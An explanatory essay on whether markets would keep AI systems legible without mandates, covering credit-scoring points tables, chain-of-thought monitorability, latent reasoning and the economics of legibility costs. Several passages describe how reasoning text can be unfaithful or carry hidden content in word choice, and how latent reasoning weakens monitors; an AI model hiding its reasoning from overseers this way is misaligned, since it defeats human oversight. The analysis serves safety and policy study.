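# Whether competitive markets would sustain legible AI designs without mandates

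## What a legible AI design is and what a market would have to do to keep it

An AI system is legible by design when people can follow how it reaches its results by examining its working parts. Many systems are not legible in this way, and their makers instead offer an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate tool or step produces and which may not match what the system computed. It is an open question whether firms competing for customers would keep building legible systems if no law required it. The question became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported that the reasoning of their newest models was getting harder to monitor.

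### A points table and a neural network

Lending offers a clean contrast. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, built an algorithm that learns short points tables from data, and ran it on loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. One of the tables it produced has five lines:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| No record of when a lender last inquired about the applicant | −4 |
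| Zero months since the last inquiry (a missing record also counts) | +2 |
| 12 or fewer accounts in good standing | +2 |
| Outside risk estimate of 70 or lower | +3 |
| Outside risk estimate of 79 or lower | +3 |

The lender adds up the points and looks up the risk of default, which is 13.2% at a score of 0, 50% at 5, and 86.8% at 10. An applicant with an outside estimate of 75, twenty good accounts and an inquiry this month scores 5. Without the recent inquiry, the score would be 3 and the risk 32%. Most of the appeal is that anyone can check this by hand. But two of the five lines depend on the outside risk estimate, and the table doesn't show how anyone calculated it, so the model is legible only as far back as its inputs.

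A neural network could score the same applicants. FICO tried something close to this in 2018, when it used neural networks to rebuild its own score, normally a set of readable scorecards, on the same data. Each unit in the network's first layer takes the applicant's details as numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curve to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Later layers do the same with the results they receive, and the last layer gives a probability of default. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs past loans through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Engineers choose the layout and the data, but nobody writes the rules. For tasks like recognising a face or continuing a sentence, nobody could write them, because people do these things without being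 able to state how.

The lender's engineers can inspect the finished weights, but they learn almost nothing from them about why the lender refused a particular applicant. So the lender adds an explanation tool, which estimates which variables mattered most. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who also worked on *FasterRisk*, is the best-known critic of this practice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that an explanation matching the model everywhere would be the model, and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader cannot tell which.

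A model built to explain another can also match its outputs for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record and never uses race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone, and would then wrongly explain them by race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. A rough summary from an explanation tool can still help an engineer find a fault, but it does not make the design legible.

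The points table may give up no accuracy on this kind of problem. *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin's statement to the US Senate, reports that models small enough to fit on an index card match deep learning on FICO's data. Much of the work behind that claim comes from Rudin's own group, and Rudin limits the claim to data that fits in a spreadsheet. Complex models do better on images, speech and language, and those complex models are what the large AI developers sell.

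### The range of designs

Points tables and short rule lists are among the most readable models. Rudin gives a rule list that, in full, predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three.

Some designers keep the layered arithmetic of a neural network but tie its parts to ideas that people already have names for. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes a loan model that sorts credit-history variables into subscales, calculates a probability of default from each, and combines these in a final layer. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) later describes every unit in the model's hidden layer as one of these subscales, so a loan officer can see which part of an applicant's history drove the result. The image classifier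 ProtoPNet applies a similar idea to photographs, comparing parts of a bird with parts of typical birds of each species and adding up the similarity scores. A person can follow the comparisons, but the arithmetic that rates two patches as alike is as opaque as in any other network.

Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have too many weights for anyone to read and mostly no built-in concepts. But many of them produce a chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself on the way to an answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down working in a hard maths problem. The model can only get so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result, takes it back in as input and continues. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*,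 explain why the model can depend on this text. In the transformer, the architecture under nearly all leading models, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written text, so a long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through it.

This makes the chain of thought hard to classify. On a hard problem, the model needs the text to reach the answer, so the text is part of the computation. On an easy one, the model may reach the answer in its first pass and then write plausible reasons for it, which makes the text an after-the-fact explanation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists two further ways the text can mislead: it can support a calculation that it does not describe, or carry hidden content in its choice and order of words. So a model that reasons in text is legible by design only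 to the extent that it needs the text and the text means what it appears to mean.

Latent reasoning, which some writers call neuralese, is at the opaque end. The model reasons in its internal numbers and never writes that reasoning as text. Research models that do this exist, but according to Davies and Bearman, nobody has confirmed one among the leading commercial systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be a little way towards that end. Press reports described a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it writes anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023, which would mean Astra still writes out much of its reasoning. But OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor,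 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Monitorability means how far an overseer can tell what a system is doing or intends from its reasoning and actions. It overlaps with legibility, but a system can have one without the other. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared written with latent reasoning on mathematics and question-answering tasks, and considered tools that read the model's internal numbers or turn them into text. Whether latent reasoning was less monitorable depended on the task and the monitor. If that held for the largest models, a developer could abandon readable reasoning and still monitor its systems to some extent. But it would be relying on after-the-fact tools, so Rudin's question about which tenth is wrong would apply again.

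### Legible to whom

A system is legible to a group if that group can follow how it works. The people who built a system may understand it perfectly when nobody else can, so it helps to consider developer, customer and public legibility separately.

OpenAI's reasoning models have a fair amount of developer legibility but very little of the other kinds. The company can read the raw chain of thought and uses it for monitoring, but neither its customers nor the general public can see it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company does not expose the raw reasoning but bills for it as output. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens (roughly word fragments) are reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only 162. Customers can ask for a summary, but a summary is an after-the-fact explanation. Davies and Bearman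 recount that several developers gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to raw chains of thought under agreed terms. This extends access to a few vetted readers, but not to the public.

Anyone who claims that the market will supply legibility therefore has to specify who would be able to read the models. A firm might, for sound commercial reasons, keep its models readable to its own engineers for decades, while customers and regulators never see the reasoning.

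### What "sustain" and "without mandates" mean

A market sustains legible designs if they keep a substantial share of important uses after a cheaper or stronger opaque design becomes available. Readable chains of thought spread because writing out the steps made models better at hard problems, and no leading developer was selling a clearly superior opaque alternative. Their popularity up to 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what firms will do once such an alternative exists. Recurrent depth looks like an early version of the choice between legible and opaque designs. Kahn (2026) notes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the technique can cut the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of the best models.

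"Important uses" are those where a mistake does serious harm or is hard to undo, such as credit, medical decisions, or software agents acting on live computer systems. Points tables found only in textbooks would not meet this standard. "Substantial share" has no natural cut-off, but a majority seems too strict, and one hospital in fifty is plainly too few.

Legibility can also decline while the product looks the same. A model might still print a chain of thought that it no longer needs, or that people can no longer read, so counting the products that display some reasoning would overstate how much legibility had survived. Davies and Bearman propose tracking this decline with several measurements, including a readability rating from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) and a set of tests for whether the text reflects the model's computation.

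A mandate is a government rule, set in law or in a contract the government signs as a buyer, that requires a design property. Rudin has proposed one that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Without mandates, a bank can still write legibility into its contract with a supplier, courts can award damages when a system causes harm, industry bodies can publish standards, and rival developers can agree to keep reasoning in text. A law requiring developers to publish readability scores would be a borderline case, since it would change their incentives without telling them what to build.

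By this test, the loan example that began the contrast is poor evidence about free markets. Rahman, a FICO scientist, notes in *Combining machine learning and scorecards to assess credit risk* that many regulations already require lenders to be able to explain their models to regulators, and often to consumers. Readable scorecards may have lasted because they are good business or because of those rules, and we can't tell which from lending alone. A rule requiring explanations is also weaker than a rule about design. Rudin complains that European data-protection law requires only an explanation and leaves unclear whether it must be faithful to the model, so a firm might comply by adding an explanation tool to a black box.

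### Two opposed expectations

One camp expects legibility to pay for itself, much as readable code did for programmers. Engineers find faults faster in a system they can follow, and they learn more from each failure. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid in which the competing algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, which let the team correct the data and discard false assumptions. Something similar may hold for language models. OpenAI already uses significant computing power to monitor Astra whenever customers have it use tools, and Pachocki calls strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of the company's research. If this camp is right, an opaque design can compete only if it saves more money than its untraceable faults cost, which could be a lot in important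 uses.

The other camp expects firms to drop legibility because its main benefit goes to people who do not pay for it, which would make it a public good that markets undersupply. Opacity can also be more profitable. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and requires a paid licence, while the three-rule list is free and about as accurate on data from one Florida county, yet Rudin found that this had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary models. Davies and Bearman argue that each AI developer may hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability without some assurance that its competitors will do the same, and they note that OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of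 thought as they become more capable. If so, a developer that wanted to hold legibility steady would have to give up more with each generation.

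## How the value of legibility divides between the firm, its customers and everyone else

Each camp may be right about a different part of the benefit, and a simple model keeps the two parts separate. Call the firm's own benefit from legibility b, and the benefit to everyone else S. Call the legibility cost c, meaning the performance, speed or money the firm gives up to keep the system readable. A profit-seeking firm keeps the legible design if b is at least c. Society gains from the design if b + S is at least c. The market fails when c falls between the two:

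b < c < b + S

If c is below b, a mandate is unnecessary because the firm will stay legible for its own reasons. If c is above b + S, the firm is right to drop legibility, and a mandate would waste money.

In an invented example, staying legible costs a firm c = 100, while the benefit is b = 60 to the firm and S = 300 to everyone else. The firm loses 40 by staying legible, but society as a whole, including the firm, gains 260. The firm therefore has a financial reason to switch to the opaque design, even if it has no bad motives.

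### What goes into b and what goes into S

A firm that makes its AI legible benefits mostly from faster debugging. It also benefits if customers trust a product they can check enough to pay more for it or stay with it longer, and if being able to show how its system reached a decision reduces what it pays out when someone sues.

The amount customers pay for legibility counts towards b, and any benefit they get beyond that belongs in S. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows how the unpaid part can arise. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, each firm bargains with it separately over a fee, and the firms then add their own training and compete for consumers. Accidents cost the firms money, so they will pay more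 for a safer model. But the developer receives only part of their gain through the fee (half, with a flat subscription and equal bargaining power), so it can end up investing too little. The firms would be willing to pay for more safety training if they acted together, but they can't do so when each bargains separately.

By contrast, competition among the firms generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. Tsoy models safety training, not legibility, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Still, the developer's shortfall arises in the model even without counting effects on people outside the supply chain.

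The rest of S goes to those outsiders. Researchers elsewhere can learn from a system they can read. Other firms get early warning of shared faults. Suppose several lenders rely on the same outside risk estimate, as the FICO points table did, and the estimate goes wrong. A lender with a readable table can trace its bad loans to the line for that estimate and warn the others, who paid nothing for the warning. Courts and regulators can check how the system reached a decision without relying on the firm's account. The largest and least certain benefit is that society can still correct the systems it depends on.

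The value of legibility to courts is easy to overstate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, civil society and researchers can act on it, but that disclosure alone does not remedy any harm. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) concludes that firms can disclose meaningful information even about technically inscrutable algorithms. S should therefore include only the benefit that depends on reading the system itself.

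Much of S is a public good, meaning that its owner cannot exclude anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats tests of AI capability as public goods and argues that firms build too few because they bear the cost while researchers, regulators and buyers share the benefit. Published findings about a readable model are also public goods, but debugging results are not, because a firm can keep them to itself. The paper adds that the problem gets worse as AI improves, since valid tests become both more valuable and more expensive. If legibility follows the same pattern, S and c will both rise, and firms will stay legible only if b keeps up with c.

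A firm can also collect b without supplying much of S, because debugging only requires that developers can read the system. Even if b were 120 instead of 60, the firm could keep its system readable only to its own engineers, and most of the 300 would never reach anyone. Opening the system to others could also increase c. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer whose disclosures make it cheaper for a later entrant to adapt a rival model. When both are fully open in the later period, the developer keeps its customer only if what it learned from serving that customer outweighs the help its earlier disclosures gave the entrant.

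Estimates of S relative to b are easier to find for innovation, which has a similar structure. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, put the return to society on an extra dollar of American firms' research at about four times the return to the firm, up from about three. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture about 2.2% of the total surplus, which would make the total about 45 times their share. The invented example, in which the total is six times the firm's share, is not unreasonably high by either standard. But a firm may well keep more of the value of legibility than of most research, because so much of that value comes from finding its own bugs.

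### How one defection can tip the rest

So far c has been fixed, but part of it depends on what rivals do. If they switch to a cheaper opaque design and cut their prices, a firm that stays legible loses customers on top of its other costs. Suppose this raises c from 100 to 180. The firm now loses 120 by staying legible. On the same arithmetic society still gains 180, but the real gain is probably closer to the original 260, because the extra 80 is mostly business that moves to rivals, which is a loss to the firm but not to society.

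An extended version of the example has five firms that gain different amounts from legibility. Each faces a cost of 100 if all its rivals are legible, and the cost rises by 20 for each rival that becomes opaque.

| Firm | b | Rivals already opaque | c | Result of staying legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| B | 110 | 1 | 120 | −10 |
| C | 130 | 2 | 140 | −10 |
| D | 150 | 3 | 160 | −10 |
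| E | 170 | 4 | 180 | −10 |

Only A wanted to abandon legibility at the start. The other four would have stayed legible if everyone else had, but A's exit made legibility unprofitable for B, B's exit made it unprofitable for C, and so on until all five were opaque. The process doesn't reverse by itself, because any firm that went back alone would face a cost of 180, which is more than any of them gains. A payment of 40 to A at the start would have kept all five legible.

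The chain depends on how far apart the numbers are. If E's benefit were 200, E would survive as the only legible supplier, and one might be enough for hospitals or banks that insisted on a legible system.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the AI race more starkly: accelerating pays whatever the others do. If that were true of dropping legibility, there would be no tipping point, because nobody would have stayed in the first place. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that it depends on how much danger the firms share. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed speed, g. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Everything then turns on a single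 measure of the danger of racing, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium of the basic model.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can each be stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where both firms would do better if both held back. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so it races. Between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if either stops holding back. The threat weakens if a firm can hide its progress, because its rival finds out too late to respond.

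This model is about speed and applies only partly to legibility. Firms in the model hold back because the disaster would hurt them too, whereas most of S falls on outsiders. A firm that abandons readable reasoning therefore has less to fear, which puts it closer to the range where racing is the only stable outcome. Restraint is more likely if one firm's opaque failure would scare customers away from the whole industry, because each firm would then have a financial stake in the others' legibility.

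### Dominant firms, fast followers and open weights

A dominant firm captures more of S because most of the systems that share a fault are its own, so an early warning saves its own money. In the example, it would need to capture only 40 of the 300, about 13%, to break even at a cost of 100. At a cost of 180 it would need 40%, but a firm without serious rivals doesn't face that price war. But it also has less need to earn customers' trust, and it gains nothing when a court can read the evidence against it. So concentration probably helps developer legibility more than the other kinds.

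AI doesn't look much like a monopoly at present. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count roughly four firms at the frontier and put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about six months behind. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million, although that figure leaves out earlier research. Goldstein and Salib conclude that no leader will be able to charge monopoly prices for long.

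That would make it harder for a firm to pay for legibility with the profits from its lead. They describe a possible future in which four AI companies have vast revenues but profit margins of about 1%, similar to American grocery stores. At that margin, a legibility cost of 2% of revenue would turn the profit into a loss unless customers covered it. But they point out that AI products differ, and that people may keep paying for the one they like even if another is cheaper. A legible firm could rely on such customers. They also argue that a little market power can be useful because it pays for innovation, and it could pay for legibility in the same way.

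Open-weight models spread whichever design is cheapest. Once an efficient model is public, any firm can build on it without negotiating with its developer, and inherits its design. If the model reasons in text, everyone who runs it can read that text, while OpenAI gives its customers less access than that. If it uses latent reasoning, users can learn much less about its reasoning, even with the weights. Either way, a few developers choose the design for many users with whom they have no contract.

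### Whether society could still correct its systems

The most ambitious claim about S is that legibility protects a society's ability to steer itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this ability without any sudden AI takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, though nothing guarantees it.
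2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, as when companies use new wealth to shape the law.
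6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

Most of this argument would hold even if every AI system were perfectly readable, because it is mainly about human participation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with one funded by oil, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can ignore them. Oil has this effect even though oil wells are easy to understand. Likewise, a loan officer replaced by a points table loses as much bargaining power as one replaced by a neural network.

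Legibility matters to the deliberate half of step 2, since voters and officials can't steer what they can't follow. Kulveit and colleagues warn of AI-run bureaucracies too complex for people to review, and propose, among other remedies, requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable. Formal human approval would not be enough, because, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out, a person who understands nothing can still approve or reject an agent's output. A minister could sign every AI-drafted law without exercising any real control. Legibility might also help people catch a system pursuing a harmful reward before the damage is obvious (step 4), and recognise what has gone wrong so that they can recover (step 6).

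Even at these points, a readable design may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast and too extensive for people to oversee, and clear reasoning does not help if there is too much of it to check. People also have to be capable of checking it. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats a population's capacity to scrutinise AI outputs as itself a public good, which shrinks as individuals hand their thinking over to machines.

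Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out the public alarm, organised opposition and open conflict that might stop the decline. If that is right, legibility becomes more useful, because people will be ready to act on what they learn. But Jedlička also stresses that people react to their interpretation of events, as when a rumour of insolvency brings down a sound bank. Opposition could therefore arise even if nobody understood the systems, and legibility would mostly help opponents choose the right targets.

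So this part of S could be very large if people keep enough power to act on what they read, and close to zero otherwise. Either way, a firm has little reason to take it into account, because no single firm's choice of design determines the outcome.

### The objection that nobody understands markets either

People already rely on systems that no one understands, and often benefit from them. The policy writer Dean Ball develops this objection in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Ball describes markets as emergent orders, which result from human action but not from human design. Evolution and brains are other examples. All of them find what works by searching a huge range of possibilities, with no plan that anyone could read afterwards. Ball puts neural networks in the same category because developers grow them through training and do not design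 how they function.

Ball also draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that for some processes, even a person who knows all the rules can find out what will happen only by doing as much computation as the process itself. Wolfram thinks machine learning owes much of its success to such processes, and that requiring it to stay understandable would cut it off from them. Ball accepts that there may be a trade-off between a network's interpretability and its power, but expects good engineering to make networks fairly predictable anyway, and sees little future for rules that demand perfect explanations.

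In terms of the model, the objection is that S is small and c is large. S is small if society has other ways of controlling what it doesn't understand. For example, *Beyond Explainability* (2025) proposes that regulators check that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, especially where explanations are technically or economically infeasible. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys’ opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues that managing opacity has been part of the art of government since the eighteenth century.

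The comparison with markets is weaker than it looks. Nobody understands a whole market, but its participants can usually say why they bought or sold, and they leave contracts and accounts that a court can read. Legible AI design would similarly keep the parts readable, without guaranteeing that anyone could understand the whole. The history in Crooked Timber's essay also fits this reply, because it links growing opacity to the growth of the state as a "machinery of record" that certifies facts for others to use. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right that markets have served people largely because they depended on people, long experience with human traders is poor evidence about an economy that opaque machines run for themselves.

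Testing outputs is a more serious alternative. It can catch many failures without any insight into the system, but it covers only the conditions someone thought to test, and a failed test doesn't reveal the cause. The legal scholar Zittrain (2022) uses the term "intellectual debt" for reliance on things that work before anyone knows why, and proposes a balance sheet of that debt, with academics free to scrutinise the systems. This seems a sensible partial answer to the objection, because society could leave many systems unexplained and focus on those where an unexplained failure would do the most damage.

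In the invented example, society gains from legibility as long as S is above 40, so the opaque design would be better for society overall only if testing and other safeguards replaced more than 260 of the 300. The claim about cost is harder to answer. If a readable design gives up much of what makes neural networks powerful, c might be 400, which is more than the full benefit of 360. Rudin found no such penalty on data organized in tables, but Wolfram's argument is strongest for the large networks people increasingly depend on.

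## What legibility costs in performance and computing

Measured legibility costs run from nothing to a thousandfold increase in computing, depending on the design and the task.

### Tables of data

In a public competition in 2018, FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model of loan default from about 10,000 home-equity applications and then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a model that needed no separate explanation and was about as accurate as the black boxes.

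Rudin gives a general reason to expect this. When data are noisy, many different models reach nearly the same accuracy, because none of them can predict the noise. If that set of models is large, it probably includes at least one that people can read. The argument shows only that a readable model is likely to exist, and finding it can take a lot of computing and expert time. *FasterRisk*, the program that produced the points table for loans, cut the computing time to minutes.

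Sometimes the readable model is also the more practical one. Doctors use a score called 2HELPS2B to estimate a hospital patient's risk of a seizure. They give one point for each of five signs, such as a past seizure, and two points for brief bursts of rhythmic activity on the brain recording. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, and 6 or more means a risk above 95%. The name helps doctors remember the items, so they can work out the score at the bedside without software.

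*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. It also criticises most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model, and notes that the field developed on low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online adverts. On tables of data, legibility often requires almost no sacrifice, yet many firms still choose the opaque design, which weakens the case that the market will choose legibility whenever the sacrifice is small.

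The parity depends on each column already having a meaning. "Months since the last inquiry" is a usable concept, but the brightness of one pixel is not, so an image model has to construct its own concepts. Medicine relies heavily on such models. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* reports that American regulators had authorised at least 581 AI models for medical decisions by 2023, nearly 400 of them to help radiologists. Rudin's group has been building readable vision networks for this kind of work, but the index-card result doesn't carry over to images, still less to language.

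### Language models built to be read

The most literal way to make a network legible is to give it so few connections that people can trace them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. The circuit that remained was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

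One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Two units in an early layer detect the opening mark and its type. A later part of the network copies the type forward from the opening mark's position. The full circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and a person can check every one.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better engineering could close some of this gap, but probably not most of it. AI chips get their speed by multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for this handle about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Blocks from a sparse model are nearly all zeros, so the fast circuits would spend most of their operations multiplying by zero. A chip designed for sparse models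 would have to route each weight individually, and the extra wiring would take up space that an ordinary chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models cannot catch up in efficiency and are unlikely ever to match the leading systems.

Reading the circuits also takes work. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three they examined closely, even though the tasks were about as simple as matching brackets. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that this work might be automated, since it finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. For now, weight-sparse models are useful for research, but a firm could not sell them.

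The start-up Guide Labs took an approach that needs much less computing, making only the last stage of its model readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The team first labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with some 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Just before the model outputs each word, an added module rebuilds the model's internal state as a sum of labelled concepts, concepts learned without labels, and a remainder. The final step only multiplies and adds, so the module can show exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score.

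The module makes up 4% of the model's weights, and the share would fall below 1% in the largest models. To measure the loss in performance, the team trained smaller models with and without it and found a small gap that did not grow with scale. Guide Labs' summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also compares Steerling-8B with other open models on seven standard tests:

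| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 10% behind. But the table is weak evidence of how much of that gap comes from legibility, because the models differ in too many other ways. OLMo 2, for example, beats LLaMA3 with a quarter of the computing. The paired runs are better evidence, though they used models with far fewer than 8 billion weights, and the finished model did slightly worse than predicted from those runs. The compute figures also leave out the work of labelling a trillion tokens.

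Steerling-8B is also less legible than a points table. About 88% of the influence on each word passes through the concepts, and the model found some of those itself, without a human label. The layers that determine which concepts apply are as opaque as those in any other model. Guide Labs itself says that Steerling-8B is not fully transparent. Seeing the concepts also does not guarantee that anyone can fix a mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B alongside an ordinary model and concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct errors even when the models' internal representations were nearly perfect.

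### Whether a tenfold cost could still sell

A LessWrong essay, *black boxes for low stakes interpretable ai for high stakes*, argues that fully interpretable models would support a multi-billion-dollar industry even if they were ten times less efficient. It proposes keeping general black boxes for work like checkable mathematical proofs and using narrow, interpretable models in banks, power grids and medicine. Narrow models are already small. Networks for medical images, for example, have roughly 10 to 150 million weights, so a tenfold increase would be practical.

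The penalty matters more when computing makes up more of the price. Suppose a hospital pays $20 for an AI reading of a scan and the computing costs 10 cents. A tenfold penalty would add 90 cents, or 4.5% of the price. The hundredfold penalty of a weight-sparse model would raise the computing cost to $10, half the price, and a thousandfold penalty would raise it to $100. For a chatbot that spends half its revenue on computing, even a tenfold penalty would raise the computing cost to five times its revenue.

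It seems plausible that customers would buy legible AI at the right price. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that opacity keeps AI out of many applications, including high-stakes financial ones. In those applications, a legible product would have no opaque rival to undercut it. But nobody has such a product. One researcher who works on tensor-transformers, a design that should be easier to analyse, estimates that they run at most 15% slower than ordinary transformers, but admits that the design has not solved interpretability and that further constraints could add to the performance penalty.

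### Why text is a narrow channel

Chains of thought are the one form of legibility that leading developers already have at scale. What it would cost to keep them depends on how a transformer works:

1. The model splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers.
2. A stack of layers, often dozens, updates these lists. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed, at this position and at earlier ones.
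3. The top layer scores every possible next token, and the program picks one.
4. The model adds that token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

Because of the last step, long reasoning has to pass through the text, which carries very little information per token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits.

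A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, weakens this constraint by sending the numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built one with two layers at the start, four in the loop and two at the end. With 32 passes through the loop, its 8 stored layers do the work of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The model had 3.5 billion weights, and on some reasoning tests it kept improving until it used as much computing as an ordinary model with 50 billion. Press reports attributed this technique to GPT-6 Astra. The technique is commercially appealing because a firm can store a small model and use extra computing only on hard questions.

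Other designs drop the written token. The model feeds the top layer's list of numbers back into the bottom layer as the input for its next reasoning step, which preserves all the detail but leaves no text for people to read.

### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a measure called opaque serial depth. They break a model's arithmetic into simple operations and mark the points where people can read something, such as a written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two readable points, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same thing as the model. Operations that can run in parallel do not add to the depth.

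A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 9 steps. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, multiplying and then applying a curve. The second takes 4, because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairs and applies a curve. The output takes 3, one to multiply and two to add.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper limits of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-weight version and 11,662 steps for the 27-billion-weight version. Making an ordinary transformer 27 times larger raises the limit only 2.6-fold, and doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the larger model's limit. Changing the architecture has a far bigger effect. In a recurrent network that passes its state from token to token, the limit grows in proportion to the length of the text. Each unwritten thought adds another pass through all the model's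 layers, and a permanent memory that nobody can read removes the limit.

The effect of legibility on performance and computing depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or whether training pushed the text to resemble human writing. They warn that much heavier reasoning training could weaken the second test. A model could then have a low score and still write text that nobody understands.

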